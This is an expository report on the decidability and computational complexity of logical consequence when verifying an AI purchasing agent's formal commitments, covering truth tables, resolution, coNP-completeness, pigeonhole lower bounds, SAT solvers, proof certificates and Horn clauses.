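# Decidability and complexity of logical consequence in verifying the commitments of AI agents

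## What is being asked when an agent's commitments are verified?

A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it must be true whenever they all are. People who write down rules can use logical consequence to find out what the rules require in a particular case. AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf by sending messages, placing orders or moving money, work under such rules. If the people who deploy an agent write its commitments in a formal language, then an auditor, a trading partner or another program can calculate what the commitments require. How much they can calculate depends on the language. Decidability concerns whether any algorithm can answer all the questions of a given kind, and computational complexity concerns how much time and memory the best algorithm needs.

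Both subjects are much older than the agents. The encyclopedia entry *Agent verification* links the growing difficulty of giving assurances about agents to the arrival of agents built on language models (neural networks that generate text), especially their rapid deployment in 2025. According to the entry, regulators and designers favour formal methods, which use mathematical proof rather than testing, where a mistake could kill people or lose a lot of money.

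### A purchasing agent and its knowledge base

Suppose an agent that buys supplies for a company has two commitments: it will pay only suppliers on the company's approved list, and it will make a large payment only with a manager's approval. A large invoice arrives, and no manager has approved it. Do the commitments allow the agent to pay?

Propositional logic is the simplest language in which to put the question. Its smallest sentences, the atoms, are either true or false and have no inner structure. Connectives join them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Four atoms are enough here. *Pay* means that the agent pays this invoice, *listed* that the supplier is on the approved list, *large* that the amount is over the limit, and *signed* that a manager has approved the payment. The knowledge base, a finite set of sentences taken as given, is then:

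- pay → listed (the supplier rule)
- (pay ∧ large) → signed (the approval rule)
- large
- ¬signed

The two rules are the commitments, and the other two sentences are facts about the invoice. "Pay only listed suppliers" becomes pay → listed. The reverse, listed → pay, would commit the agent to paying every supplier on the list.

An interpretation assigns true or false to each atom, so four atoms have 2⁴ = 16 interpretations. A model of the knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all of its sentences true. Twelve of the sixteen fail at once, because they make *large* false or *signed* true. That leaves four:

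| pay | listed | supplier rule | approval rule | model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | no |
| true | false | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | true | true | yes |

A sentence g is a logical consequence of a knowledge base KB, written KB ⊨ g, if g is true in every model of KB. *5.1 Propositions*, a section of an online textbook on artint.info, gives this definition, and the textbook traces its semantics to Tarski in *5 Propositions and Inference*. *Pay* is false in both models, so ¬pay is a logical consequence of the commitments and the facts, which together rule out the payment.

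*Listed* is true in one model and false in the other, so neither *listed* nor its negation follows. If the verifier deletes ¬signed, the knowledge base has five models. The agent pays in one of them (a listed supplier, with a signature), so neither *pay* nor its negation follows, even though *pay* is false in the other four. An empty approval field in the company's records is therefore not the same as the sentence ¬signed, and someone has to decide that the empty field justifies the sentence.

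As Singh, Rao and Georgeff point out in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on logic for distributed artificial intelligence, p → q is true whenever p is false, whatever q may be. An agent that never pays anybody therefore satisfies both rules. That seems right for a pair of prohibitions, though the company would presumably want another commitment to ensure that its bills get paid.

In this report, "model" always means an interpretation in which the whole knowledge base is true. Usage varies, and Stanford CS221's *Logic*, a set of lecture slides, applies the word to every assignment of truth values, including those that make the knowledge base false. It also describes the clash with the machine-learning sense as unfortunate.

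### Consistency, consequence and conformance

*Verification and Compliance Testing* (Guerin and Pitt, 2003) considers agents that take on legally binding contracts, and its framework allows several notions of verification. For the purchasing agent, it helps to distinguish three tasks.

Commitments are consistent if they can all hold together, meaning that the knowledge base has a model, and those in the example are. But suppose the company adds a third commitment, to pay every invoice that falls due (due → pay). The three commitments are still consistent by themselves, because an interpretation can make *due* false. Add the facts that this invoice is due, large and unsigned, and no model remains. The third rule created this conflict, but a consistency check on the rules alone would have missed it. A better check would test whether, for every combination of facts that might arise, the agent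 has some course of action that keeps all its commitments. Inconsistency also makes later checks of logical consequence useless, because when there are no models, every sentence is trivially true in all of them, so *pay* and ¬pay both follow.

Testing consequence means checking whether the commitments settle a given case, as they settled the unsigned invoice. A program that tests consistency can also test consequence, because KB ⊨ g holds exactly when KB together with ¬g has no model. For the invoice, adding *pay* to the four sentences above leaves no model, so they entail ¬*pay*. Both tests need only the sentences, so the verifier could run them before anyone had built the agent.

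Conformance is the question of whether the agent behaves as its commitments require, and a verifier cannot settle it from the sentences in the knowledge base alone. Even if ¬pay follows from the knowledge base, the agent may still pay, because the approval rule is a sentence about what the agent does, and the verifier has assumed that it is true. If the agent does pay, the rule is false in the actual world and, as artint.info cautions about false axioms in general, nothing guarantees that the computed answers are true there.

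To check conformance, the verifier needs some description of the agent: its program, its design, or a record of what it did. In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh (1999) considered agents trading on the open web, where vendors may keep the designs secret and only behaviour can be checked. They noted that one improper run shows that the agent is faulty, but a proper run does not show that the next will be proper, since the agent may act differently in other circumstances. Methods that start from the design can aim to cover all runs, but they cannot be used when the design is unavailable.

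*Theorem Proving for Verification* (Harrison, 2008) distinguishes the actual system, a mathematical description of its design, the formal specification, and the actual requirements. Formal verification connects only the design description and the specification. It doesn't prove that the system matches the description or that the specification captures the requirements. In the purchasing example, the specification is the pair of rules, but the company may have wanted to prevent anyone from splitting one large invoice into five small ones. No calculation from pay → listed would reveal that requirement.

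It also matters who does the calculating. Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish a logic that the agent uses in its own reasoning from one that a designer uses to specify and verify the agent from outside. They would like one language to serve both purposes but doubt that it generally can. An agent that must answer in real time needs fast inference, while a designer describing many agents that act independently needs an expressive language.

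### Deriving an answer

The definition of consequence determines which answers are right but does not give a way to find them. We found the answer here with the table, but there is a shorter way. From ¬signed and the approval rule, we can infer ¬(pay ∧ large), because if *pay* and *large* were both true, *signed* would be too. From this and *large*, we can infer ¬pay. A derivation is a sequence of steps like these, each applying a fixed rule that a machine can check. KB ⊢ g means that a given procedure can derive g from KB.

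*5.2.2 Proofs*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sets two standards for such a procedure. It is sound if it derives only consequences of the knowledge base (whenever KB ⊢ g, also KB ⊨ g), and complete if it can derive all of them (whenever KB ⊨ g, also KB ⊢ g). A procedure that inferred *pay* from *listed* and *pay → listed* would be unsound, and it would approve any invoice from a listed supplier. A procedure that can only pass from a rule and its satisfied condition to the rule's conclusion is sound, but it never derives *¬pay*, so it is incomplete for knowledge bases like this one. A verifier who treated the failure to derive *¬pay* as permission to pay would also approve payments that should be refused. The UMBC course notes *Knowledge-Based Agents* stress soundness because a program that reasons from sentences usually has no independent access to the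 world, and so cannot detect its own errors.

"Complete" has a second sense, which applies to theories. A theory is complete if, for each sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. The purchasing knowledge base is not complete in this sense, because it proves neither *listed* nor ¬listed. The truth-table procedure is still complete for it in the first sense, which describes a method of proof. A complete theory would be undesirable as a set of commitments, because it would settle every sentence about the agent's conduct and leave the agent nothing to decide.

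### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right yes or no. Common synonyms are "computable", "solvable" and "recursive", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). Consequence in propositional logic is decidable because a machine can check every row of the finite truth table.

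A class of questions is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Logical consequence is semi-decidable in any logic that has a sound and complete proof procedure whose steps a machine can check. A verifier can list the possible derivations, shortest first, and stop when one ends in g. This search eventually finds a derivation if g is a consequence, but may never end if it isn't, and the verifier can't tell at any point whether searching longer would help. Consequence in first-order logic, where a single sentence can cover all suppliers, is semi-decidable but not decidable.

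Searching for derivations of g and ¬g at the same time decides whether g follows from an agent's commitments if those commitments form a complete theory, because one of the two searches must succeed. But commitments are usually incomplete, and when they imply neither g nor ¬g, both searches can run forever.

Decidability is a property of an infinite class of questions. Any single question, such as whether these four sentences entail ¬pay, has a fixed answer, and a program that simply prints that answer is an algorithm for it, though a useless one. An undecidability theorem shows that no single algorithm correctly answers every question in the class, but a verifier may still be able to answer a particular one.

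### The ladder of complexity classes

Decidable is a generous word. The table for four atoms has 16 rows, but for 100 atoms it has about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by how the cost of solving them grows with the length n of the input. These are the classes that matter for logical consequence, with examples mostly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*:

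| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | an algorithm decides it in time bounded by a polynomial in n | do two numbers have no common factor? |
| NP | every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time | does a propositional knowledge base have a model? |
| coNP | every "no" has such a certificate | is a propositional formula true in all interpretations? |
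| PSPACE | an algorithm decides it in polynomial memory, however long it takes | is a formula with "for all" and "there is" over truth values true? |
| EXPTIME | an algorithm decides it in time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | can White force a win from a given position in chess on an n × n board? |
| NEXPTIME | like NP, but with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them | some restricted forms of first-order satisfiability |

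The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* explains NP with a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check. For a knowledge base, the certificate of satisfiability is a model. For consequence, the easy certificate is for a negative answer, since a single model of the knowledge base in which g is false proves that g does not follow.

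The improved consistency check, which tests whether for every combination of facts there is a way to keep all the commitments, is in PSPACE. It is low in that class because it has only one "for all" followed by one "there is". If facts and decisions alternate over many rounds, as in a long negotiation, the quantifiers alternate too, and the problem has the form of a two-player game.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, which lies inside NEXPTIME. Few of these inclusions are known to be strict. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that NP is smaller than NEXPTIME. Whether P differs from NP, or NP from coNP, is still open, though most researchers expect that both pairs differ.

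A problem is complete for a class, in a third sense of "complete", if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. For completeness within P, the translation must use fewer computational resources, because otherwise nearly every problem in P would qualify. Complete problems are the hardest in their class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, while an EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

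These complexity results describe the worst case. Complexity is a property of a problem, which is an infinite set of instances, and running time at length n is the maximum over all inputs of that length. We therefore can't infer from a completeness result how long one particular knowledge base will take. The purchasing example belongs to a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm, yet it took only four rows of a table. *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* also notes that a problem may be easier in practice if the hard inputs don't arise. Conversely, a polynomial-time algorithm can be unusable, since one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps would not finish in any realistic amount of time.

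Still, dismissing the worst case would be rash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record the common observation that the worst case is often a more reliable measure of difficulty than the average case, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Those assumptions may be hard to defend when verifying commitments, because other parties supply some of the inputs, and a party that wants the check to time out has a reason to look for inputs that make it slow.

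## How hard is it to derive the consequences of a propositional knowledge base?

The previous section reduced consequence to consistency. KB ⊨ g exactly when KB ∪ {¬g} has no model, because any model of KB ∪ {¬g} is a model of KB in which g is false. A refutation is a proof that a set of sentences has no model. To decide whether KB ⊨ g in propositional logic, we therefore find either a model of KB ∪ {¬g} or a refutation of it.

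A truth table settles by brute force whether a conclusion follows, but it needs 2ⁿ rows for n atoms. Each extra atom doubles the number of rows, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Checking each row faster would not help much. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this in their lecture slides on knowledge representation. A program can solve a system of linear equations quickly, but if each of thirty conditions offers a choice between two equations, it has about a billion systems to solve.

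### Resolution

Resolution works on the sentences themselves and never lists the interpretations. It requires them in the form of clauses. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by "or". The implication p → q becomes the clause ¬p ∨ q, and a program can turn any propositional sentence into a set of clauses. (A direct translation may be exponentially longer than the original, so programs usually introduce new atoms as names for parts of the sentence. The result stays short, and it has a model exactly when the original does.)

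Resolution has only one rule, which derives A ∨ B from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, where A and B stand for the remaining literals. The rule is sound because B must be true if x is true, and A must be true if x is false.

To show that the commitments rule out paying the unsigned invoice, the verifier adds the negation of ¬pay, which is just *pay*, and derives a contradiction:

| Step | Clause | Where it comes from |
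|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬pay ∨ listed | supplier rule |
| 2 | ¬pay ∨ ¬large ∨ signed | approval rule |
| 3 | large | fact |
| 4 | ¬signed | fact |
| 5 | pay | negation of the query |
| 6 | ¬large ∨ signed | steps 2 and 5 |
| 7 | signed | steps 3 and 6 |
| 8 | the empty clause | steps 4 and 7 |

The empty clause has no literal that could be true, so no interpretation satisfies it, and none satisfies clauses 1 to 5 together. The refutation never uses clause 1, so an auditor can see that the prohibition follows from the approval rule and the two facts, whether or not the supplier is on the list.

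Resolution is also complete for refutation, meaning that it can refute every set of clauses that has no model (Pitassi and Orshansky, 2025, *Resolution Lower Bounds Via The Pigeonhole Principle*). This can be proved by eliminating the atoms one at a time. Take an atom x, add every clause that results from resolving on x, and then delete all the clauses that contain x or ¬x. The new set has a model exactly when the old one did. Suppose an interpretation satisfied the new set, but neither value of x made it satisfy the old one. Then some clause A ∨ x would fail with x false, so A would be false, and some clause B ∨ ¬x would fail with x true, so B would be false. But A ∨ B is in the new set, so it would have to be true, which is a contradiction. Once all the atoms are gone, either the empty clause remains, or no clauses remain and the original set has a model.

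This is weaker than the completeness defined in the previous section, which requires a procedure to derive every consequence. For example, *p* ∨ *q* follows from *p*, but resolution never produces it from *p* because there is no second clause to resolve with. If the verifier instead adds the negation of *p* ∨ *q*, which gives the two clauses ¬*p* and ¬*q*, then *p* and ¬*p* yield the empty clause in one step. So a verifier can detect every consequence by refuting the negated query, but not by running resolution forwards and searching the output for the query.

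### What it could mean to derive everything

A knowledge base has infinitely many consequences, so no procedure can print them all. If g follows, so do g ∧ g, g ∧ g ∧ g, and so on. If equivalent sentences are counted as one, the number is finite but still large. The four short sentences of the purchasing knowledge base have 16 interpretations, two of which are models. A consequence must be true in both models but can be true or false in each of the other 14 interpretations, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 consequences with different meanings.

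A verifier can decide each query when it comes up, or it can compute the knowledge base's prime implicates in advance. A prime implicate is a clause that follows from the knowledge base but would no longer follow if one deleted any of its literals. Clauses that contain both an atom and its negation don't count, since they are always true. The prime implicates of the purchasing knowledge base are ¬pay, *large* and ¬signed. A clause follows from this knowledge base if and only if it contains one of these literals or both an atom and its negation. Brachman and Levesque give this test for knowledge bases that consist of literals. To check a longer sentence, the verifier rewrites it as clauses and tests each one.

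The list of prime implicates can be exponentially long. Suppose that a payment clears once n checks are done, and that either a manager or a deputy can do each check. This takes 2n + 1 rules: manager₁ → check₁, deputy₁ → check₁ and so on for each check, plus (check₁ ∧ … ∧ checkₙ) → cleared. A sufficient condition for clearance can include, for each check, the check itself, the manager's action or the deputy's action. That gives 3ⁿ clauses, each of which is a prime implicate. With twenty checks, the 41 rules have about 3.5 billion prime implicates. Yet deciding whether a particular combination of actions is enough for clearance takes only linear time, because the rules belong to a class for which such questions can be answered that quickly. Computing the list in advance therefore makes sense only if the rules seldom change, queries are frequent and the list is short.

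### Why entailment is coNP-complete

Entailment is in coNP, since a model of KB in which g is false certifies a negative answer. Showing that every other problem in coNP reduces to entailment is harder. Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) gives the argument, which describes the run of an arbitrary computer in propositional logic.

Any problem in NP can be solved by a machine that guesses a certificate and checks it within T steps, where T is a polynomial in the length of the input. In T steps the machine can reach at most T squares of its tape. Cook introduced one atom for each statement of the form "square s holds symbol i at step t", one for each "the machine is in state i at step t", and one for each "the machine is reading square s at step t". His clauses require that at each step the machine reads exactly one square and is in exactly one state, that each square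 holds exactly one symbol, that the run starts with the given input, that each step follows from the one before according to the machine's program, and that the machine ends by accepting. A model of these clauses is a complete record of an accepting run, so the clauses have a model exactly when the machine can accept the input. Writing them out takes polynomial time.

So the machine has no accepting run exactly when the clauses entail a contradiction. Every problem in coNP amounts to deciding whether some machine of this kind has no accepting run, so it can be restated as a question about entailment. A polynomial-time algorithm for entailment would therefore prove that P = NP. Cook showed that the problem is just as hard when no clause has more than three literals, although it is in P when no clause has more than two.

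A complete theory does not make consequences easy to derive either. Brachman and Levesque give the example of the clauses p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. These settle every question about *p* and *q*, since their only model makes *p* false and *q* true. But no clause states either fact, so a program has to consider cases or combine clauses to find them. A knowledge base with hundreds of atoms may have only one model, which is very hard to find.

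Cook acknowledged that he had not proved entailment hard in absolute terms. He also reported that he had found no series of examples on which the Davis–Putnam procedure, which eliminates atoms as above, must take more than polynomial time. No one proved that such examples exist for resolution in general until 1985.

### Commitments that take exponentially long to refute

Suppose an agent has n + 1 orders to place and n approved suppliers. It commits to placing every order with an approved supplier and never placing two orders with the same one. These commitments are inconsistent because there are more orders than suppliers. This is an instance of the pigeonhole principle, with orders as pigeons and suppliers as holes.

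Let xᵢⱼ mean that order i goes to supplier j, and let n be the number of suppliers. Each order i has a clause xᵢ₁ ∨ … ∨ xᵢₙ, and each supplier j has a clause ¬xᵢⱼ ∨ ¬xₖⱼ for every pair of orders i and k. With 20 suppliers and 21 orders, that makes 420 atoms and 4,221 clauses. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution refutations. Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, give the result as a lower bound on the number of steps, which grows at least as fast as 2 to the power δn for some constant δ > 0. The formulas have about n³ clauses, so the bound is exponential in the cube root of the formula size N. Later authors found other formulas whose refutations are exponential in N itself, the worst growth possible for resolution.

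Nordström and de Rezende present a proof by Pudlák that treats a refutation as a script for cross-examination. In our setting, an auditor questions an agent that claims to have kept both commitments. The auditor asks questions such as "Did order i go to supplier j?", writes down the answers, and may cross out notes to save space. To follow the script, the auditor starts from the empty clause and works backwards. At each clause, the auditor asks about the atom that the step resolved on, moves to the premise that the answers make false, and keeps only the answers needed to make it false. The auditor ends at one of the original clauses, which the notes then contradict. A short refutation therefore gives a script with few different pages of notes.

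But the script must work however the agent answers. An agent could secretly assign a random quarter of the suppliers to randomly chosen orders, and choose a supplier for another order only when the auditor has ruled out half of the suppliers for it. To beat this agent, the auditor must at some point have detailed notes on n/4 orders at once. Any single page of notes that detailed is compatible with only an exponentially small share of the possible secret assignments. The script therefore needs exponentially many pages to cover them all, so the refutation needs exponentially many steps.

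Haken's theorem applies to resolution and does not automatically carry over to other proof systems. Haken notes that extended resolution, which also allows a proof to introduce a new atom as an abbreviation for a formula, has polynomial-length proofs of the same principle. A system that reasons with linear inequalities also has such proofs, which roughly add up the orders and compare the total with the number of suppliers. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution Proofs of Generalized Pigeonhole Principles*, extended the exponential bound to cases with many more pigeons than holes, such as twice as many. They concluded that resolution cannot efficiently simulate constant-depth Frege systems, a stronger family that resembles textbook logic with a limit on how deeply formulas may nest. According to *The Power of Small Symmetries* (2026), a version of the pigeonhole principle with the holes numbered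 in binary is hard for those systems too, but has short refutations once a proof may use the fact that swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged.

Nobody knows whether some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for every propositional consequence. Such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP, and Haken's theorem rules out only resolution. Even when a short refutation exists, it may be hard to find. Atserias and Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that it is NP-hard to find a resolution refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest.

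### How SAT solvers learn clauses

SAT solvers, programs that look for a model of a set of clauses, do far better than these theorems might suggest. In 2015, Nordström wrote in *A (Biased) Proof Complexity Survey for SAT Practitioners* that the best ones already handled formulas with millions of variables but sometimes failed miserably. Most of them use conflict-driven clause learning.

Suppose the company adds two rules to the supplier and approval rules. A payment that needs a manager's signature goes out a day late (signed → delayed), and listed suppliers never receive late payments (listed → ¬delayed). A solver looking for a model sets *large* to true, then picks values for fifty atoms about other invoices, then sets *pay* to true. Some clauses now have only one literal left that could make them true, so the solver must make that literal true. The supplier rule forces *listed*, the approval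 rule forces *signed*, and the first new rule forces *delayed*. This makes the second new rule false, which is a conflict.

A simple search would undo *pay* and carry on, and might run into the same conflict again after changing any of the fifty other values. A clause-learning solver works out the cause by resolving backwards from the failed clause:

- ¬listed ∨ ¬delayed and ¬signed ∨ delayed give ¬listed ∨ ¬signed
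- with the approval rule, this gives ¬listed ∨ ¬pay ∨ ¬large
- with the supplier rule, this gives ¬pay ∨ ¬large

The solver adds ¬pay ∨ ¬large to its clauses, goes straight back to the point where it had set only *large*, and sets *pay* to false. It will never again set both atoms to true, whatever values it gives the fifty others. The company would also want to know about this learned consequence, because it means that the four rules together forbid every large payment.

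Since each learned clause comes from resolution steps, a run that ends in "no model" contains a resolution refutation. Haken's bound therefore applies to solvers that use only this method, and *Solving SAT By Computing A Stable Set Of Points In Clusters* (2025) notes that the pigeonhole formulas are hard for them despite being highly symmetric. Some solvers now use this symmetry. If the orders are interchangeable, for example, a program can assume that order 1 goes to the lowest-numbered supplier in use and add clauses that exclude the equivalent alternatives. The parallel solver described in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) runs one such program, Satsuma, before the main search.

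*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning sequential solver solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each. *Our FLoC 2026* (Schreiber's research group, 2026) reports that the 2026 sequential winner, which combined Satsuma with the solver Kissat, solved 276 problems in the same time limit. The parallel winner solved 300 within 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, and a version on 800 cores solved 301 within 200 seconds. The organisers change the problems every year, so the drop from 327 to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse.

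The share of solved problems also doesn't predict how a verifier would fare with a company's commitments, because the organisers look for difficult cases. The SAT Competition required each team to submit 20 new problems, including at least ten that an older solver couldn't solve within a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour. I expect most sets of commitments to be much easier. However, size is a poor guide to difficulty. The 420-atom pigeonhole formula is tiny by the standards of these programs, and a trading partner could hide something like it in a long contract. A verifier needs a policy for the third possible result, a timeout, and treating it as permission to pay would be a mistake.

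### Certificates

SAT solvers are large, heavily optimised programs, and they have bugs, but their answers can be checked without trusting the solver. If a solver reports that a model exists, it can print the model, and a few lines of code can check it. If it reports that there is none, it can print the clauses it learned, in order, and a separate program can confirm that each one is justified.

The competition makes this compulsory in its main track. According to Codel and colleagues, a problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time, and the checkers are formally verified. The organisers allowed 45,000 seconds for checking, nine times the limit for solving, though they observe that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and much less in a format that records the justification of each step. Some proofs were so big that the checkers ran out of memory. Schreiber's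 group entered a version of its solver that did the checking during the run, which made it perform significantly worse.

Certificates suit commitments well because the parties may not trust each other. A supplier who claims that the agent's commitments permit a payment can produce a model in which the agent pays, and an auditor who claims the opposite can produce a refutation. Finding either can take days, but the other side only needs to run the checker. However, a certificate covers only the clauses, so if someone mistranslated "pay only listed suppliers" as listed → pay, the checker would accept a correct proof about the wrong rule.

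### Inconsistent commitments

With the third commitment from the previous section, to pay every invoice that falls due, the knowledge base has no model once this invoice is due. Clause 5 in the refutation above, *pay*, then follows from the knowledge base, so the negated query is no longer needed. The remaining steps are unchanged and derive a contradiction from the knowledge base alone.

From then on, every check of logical consequence succeeds. If an auditor asks whether the commitments forbid paying this invoice, the solver finds a refutation and answers yes. It also answers yes when asked whether they require paying it, whether they forbid payments to unlisted suppliers, and whether they require such payments. A safety report that consisted only of these checks would show no failures.

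The verifier must therefore check consistency first, by running the solver on the knowledge base without a query. If the solver finds a model, the verifier keeps it as a certificate of consistency for all later queries until somebody changes a sentence in the knowledge base. A refutation found while answering a query also shows that the knowledge base is inconsistent if it never uses the negated query. A refutation that does use the negated query doesn't show that the knowledge base is consistent, because an inconsistent knowledge base can have such refutations too.

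When the check fails, the refutation shows which sentences conflict. Here they are the approval rule, the payment rule and the three facts that the invoice is due, large and unsigned. The supplier rule is not involved, and dropping any one of the five sentences would restore consistency. The company decides which one to drop.

Finding one model is still rather weak reassurance that the rules work as intended. The four rules in the solver example are consistent, because an agent that never makes a large payment satisfies all of them, but together they forbid large payments, so the approval rule never applies. To catch this, the verifier can check whether the rules have a model in which *pay* and *large* are both true, and do the same for the condition of every other rule.

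## Why are definite-clause knowledge bases easier?

The clearance rules in the previous section are all definite clauses, and a program can query them in linear time despite their billions of prime implicates. A definite clause has zero or more atoms as conditions and exactly one atom as its conclusion. If it has no conditions, it is called a fact. Because the conclusion is a single atom, a program that has established the conditions can add the conclusion and never has to retract it. The program doesn't have to consider separate cases, which can take a general SAT solver exponential time.

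Three of the four sentences in the purchasing knowledge base are definite clauses already: pay → listed, (pay ∧ large) → signed, and *large*. The fourth, ¬signed, is not, and without it ¬pay no longer follows. To stay within definite clauses, the company has to express the prohibition as an atom:

- large
- unsigned
- large → restricted
- (restricted ∧ unsigned) → forbidden
- unlisted → forbidden
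- forbidden → hold
- (hold ∧ unlisted) → report

*Unsigned* is a new atom with no built-in connection to *signed*, so somebody has to enter it as a fact.

### The bottom-up procedure

The procedure starts with an empty set C of derived atoms. It looks for a clause whose conditions are all in C and whose conclusion is not, adds the conclusion to C, and repeats until no such clause is left. A fact has no conditions, so the procedure can add it at any time.

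| Step | Clause used | Atom added to C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | large |
| 2 | unsigned | unsigned |
| 3 | large → restricted | restricted |
| 4 | (restricted ∧ unsigned) → forbidden | forbidden |
| 5 | forbidden → hold | hold |

The other two clauses need *unlisted*, which no clause supplies, so the procedure stops. The procedure always stops because it uses each clause at most once.

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* proves that the procedure is sound and that it is complete for atoms. For soundness, suppose the procedure derived some atoms that are not consequences of the knowledge base, and let h be the first. Then h is false in some model of the knowledge base. The procedure added h because it had already derived all the conditions of a clause whose conclusion is h. Those conditions were derived before h, so they are consequences and are true in the model.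 The clause therefore has true conditions and a false conclusion in the model, which is impossible because a model makes every clause true.

The proof of completeness uses the interpretation in which the atoms in C when the procedure stops are true and all others are false. If a clause were false in this interpretation, C would contain all its conditions but not its conclusion, so the procedure would have used the clause before stopping. The interpretation is therefore a model of the knowledge base. Any atom that follows from the knowledge base is true in every model, including this one, so it is in C.

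By soundness, every other model also makes all the atoms in C true, so this is the least model. Van Emden and Kowalski introduced this account of rules in 1976, and Apt and van Emden developed it further in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*. A general knowledge base need not have a least model. The sentence *p* ∨ *q* has a model in which only *p* is true and another in which only *q* is true, so a least model would have to make both atoms false, which would make the sentence false. With definite clauses, the atoms that two models have in common always form a model, because if both models make a clause's conditions true, both also make its conclusion true.

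Because the procedure is complete for atoms, it can also answer many other queries. A conjunction of atoms follows if each atom is in C. To test whether an implication such as (large ∧ unsigned) → hold follows from the rules, the verifier adds *large* and *unsigned* as facts and checks whether the procedure derives *hold*. The clearance question from the previous section has this form.

### Linear time

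A careless implementation takes quadratic time. Suppose the clauses form a chain (a₁ → a₂, a₂ → a₃ and so on) and the program reads them in reverse order. Each pass through the list then adds only one atom, so n clauses take about n passes.

Dowling and Gallier published a linear-time algorithm in 1984, although equivalent problems about grammars and databases had linear-time algorithms in the 1970s. For each clause, the program stores the number of conditions it has not yet derived, and for each atom, it stores a list of the clauses that have that atom as a condition. When the program first derives an atom, it subtracts one from the number for each clause on that atom's list. If a clause's number reaches zero, the program derives the clause's conclusion. The number for (restricted ∧ unsigned) → forbidden starts at two, drops to one when the program derives *unsigned*, and reaches zero when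 it derives *restricted*. The program subtracts at most once for each condition, so the total work is proportional to the length of the knowledge base.

The problem is nevertheless P-complete, so every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time reduces to it. Pichler (2011) proves this in *Complexity of Query Evaluation* with an encoding similar to Cook's, using the same kinds of atoms for symbols, positions and states. The rules derive the next symbol, position and state from the current ones and copy every cell that the machine isn't reading. Definite clauses are enough because this machine is deterministic and each step fixes the next, whereas Cook's machine could guess, so his clauses had to allow alternatives. The bottom-up procedure derives *accept* exactly when the machine accepts.

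Translating a problem in P into definite clauses makes the input longer, so the linear-time procedure for definite clauses doesn't give every problem in P a linear-time algorithm. Pichler's encoding of N steps has on the order of N³ rules, so if the original problem takes n² steps, the procedure takes time proportional to about n⁶. P-completeness suggests that extra processors won't always help much, since most researchers doubt that every polynomial-time problem can be divided efficiently among many processors.

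### What definite clauses cannot express

An interpretation that makes every atom true satisfies every definite clause, because it makes every conclusion true. A definite-clause knowledge base is therefore always consistent, and it never entails the negation of an atom. Since it always passes the consistency check from the previous section, passing is no evidence that the rules are sensible.

Suppose the company adds the fact *due* and the rule due → required. The bottom-up procedure now derives both *forbidden* and *required* for the same payment, but it treats them as unrelated atoms. To state that they conflict, the company has to add the Horn constraint (forbidden ∧ required) → ⊥, where the sentence ⊥ is false in every interpretation. Horn clauses comprise the definite clauses and constraints of this form.

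The procedure can treat ⊥ as one more atom, and the knowledge base is inconsistent exactly when the procedure derives ⊥. If it doesn't, the least model of the definite clauses also satisfies all the constraints. So a verifier can test a Horn knowledge base for consistency in linear time.

The original purchasing example is also a Horn problem, because ¬*signed* is equivalent to *signed* → ⊥. With *pay* added as a fact, the procedure derives *listed* and *signed*, then ⊥, so the verifier did not need a SAT solver.

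An atom such as *forbidden* only labels the payment, and the knowledge base remains compatible with *pay* unless it also contains the constraint (forbidden ∧ pay) → ⊥. Such constraints rule out forbidden actions, but with them it takes more computation to list everything the agent must not do. In *P ≠ P*, Krötzsch notes that a linear-time algorithm can compute all the atoms that must be true under a set of propositional Horn rules, but he reported that no such algorithm was known for all the atoms that must be false. The obvious method adds each atom in turn and runs the linear-time algorithm again, which takes quadratic time. This hardly matters for a single invoice, but with 100,000 possible actions and rules of similar total length, it could take about ten billion steps rather than 100,000.

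Definite clauses also entail a disjunction of atoms only if they entail one of those atoms. If *p* ∨ *q* follows, it is true in the least model, so that model contains *p* or *q*. Every atom in the least model is a consequence of the clauses. The company therefore cannot record that a supplier is either domestic or foreign without saying which. This matters when both cases lead to the same result. The sentences domestic ∨ foreign, domestic → taxform and foreign → taxform together entail that the agent must obtain a tax form, but definite clauses can't represent the first sentence. The company could write supplier → taxform instead, if someone noticed beforehand that both cases require the form.

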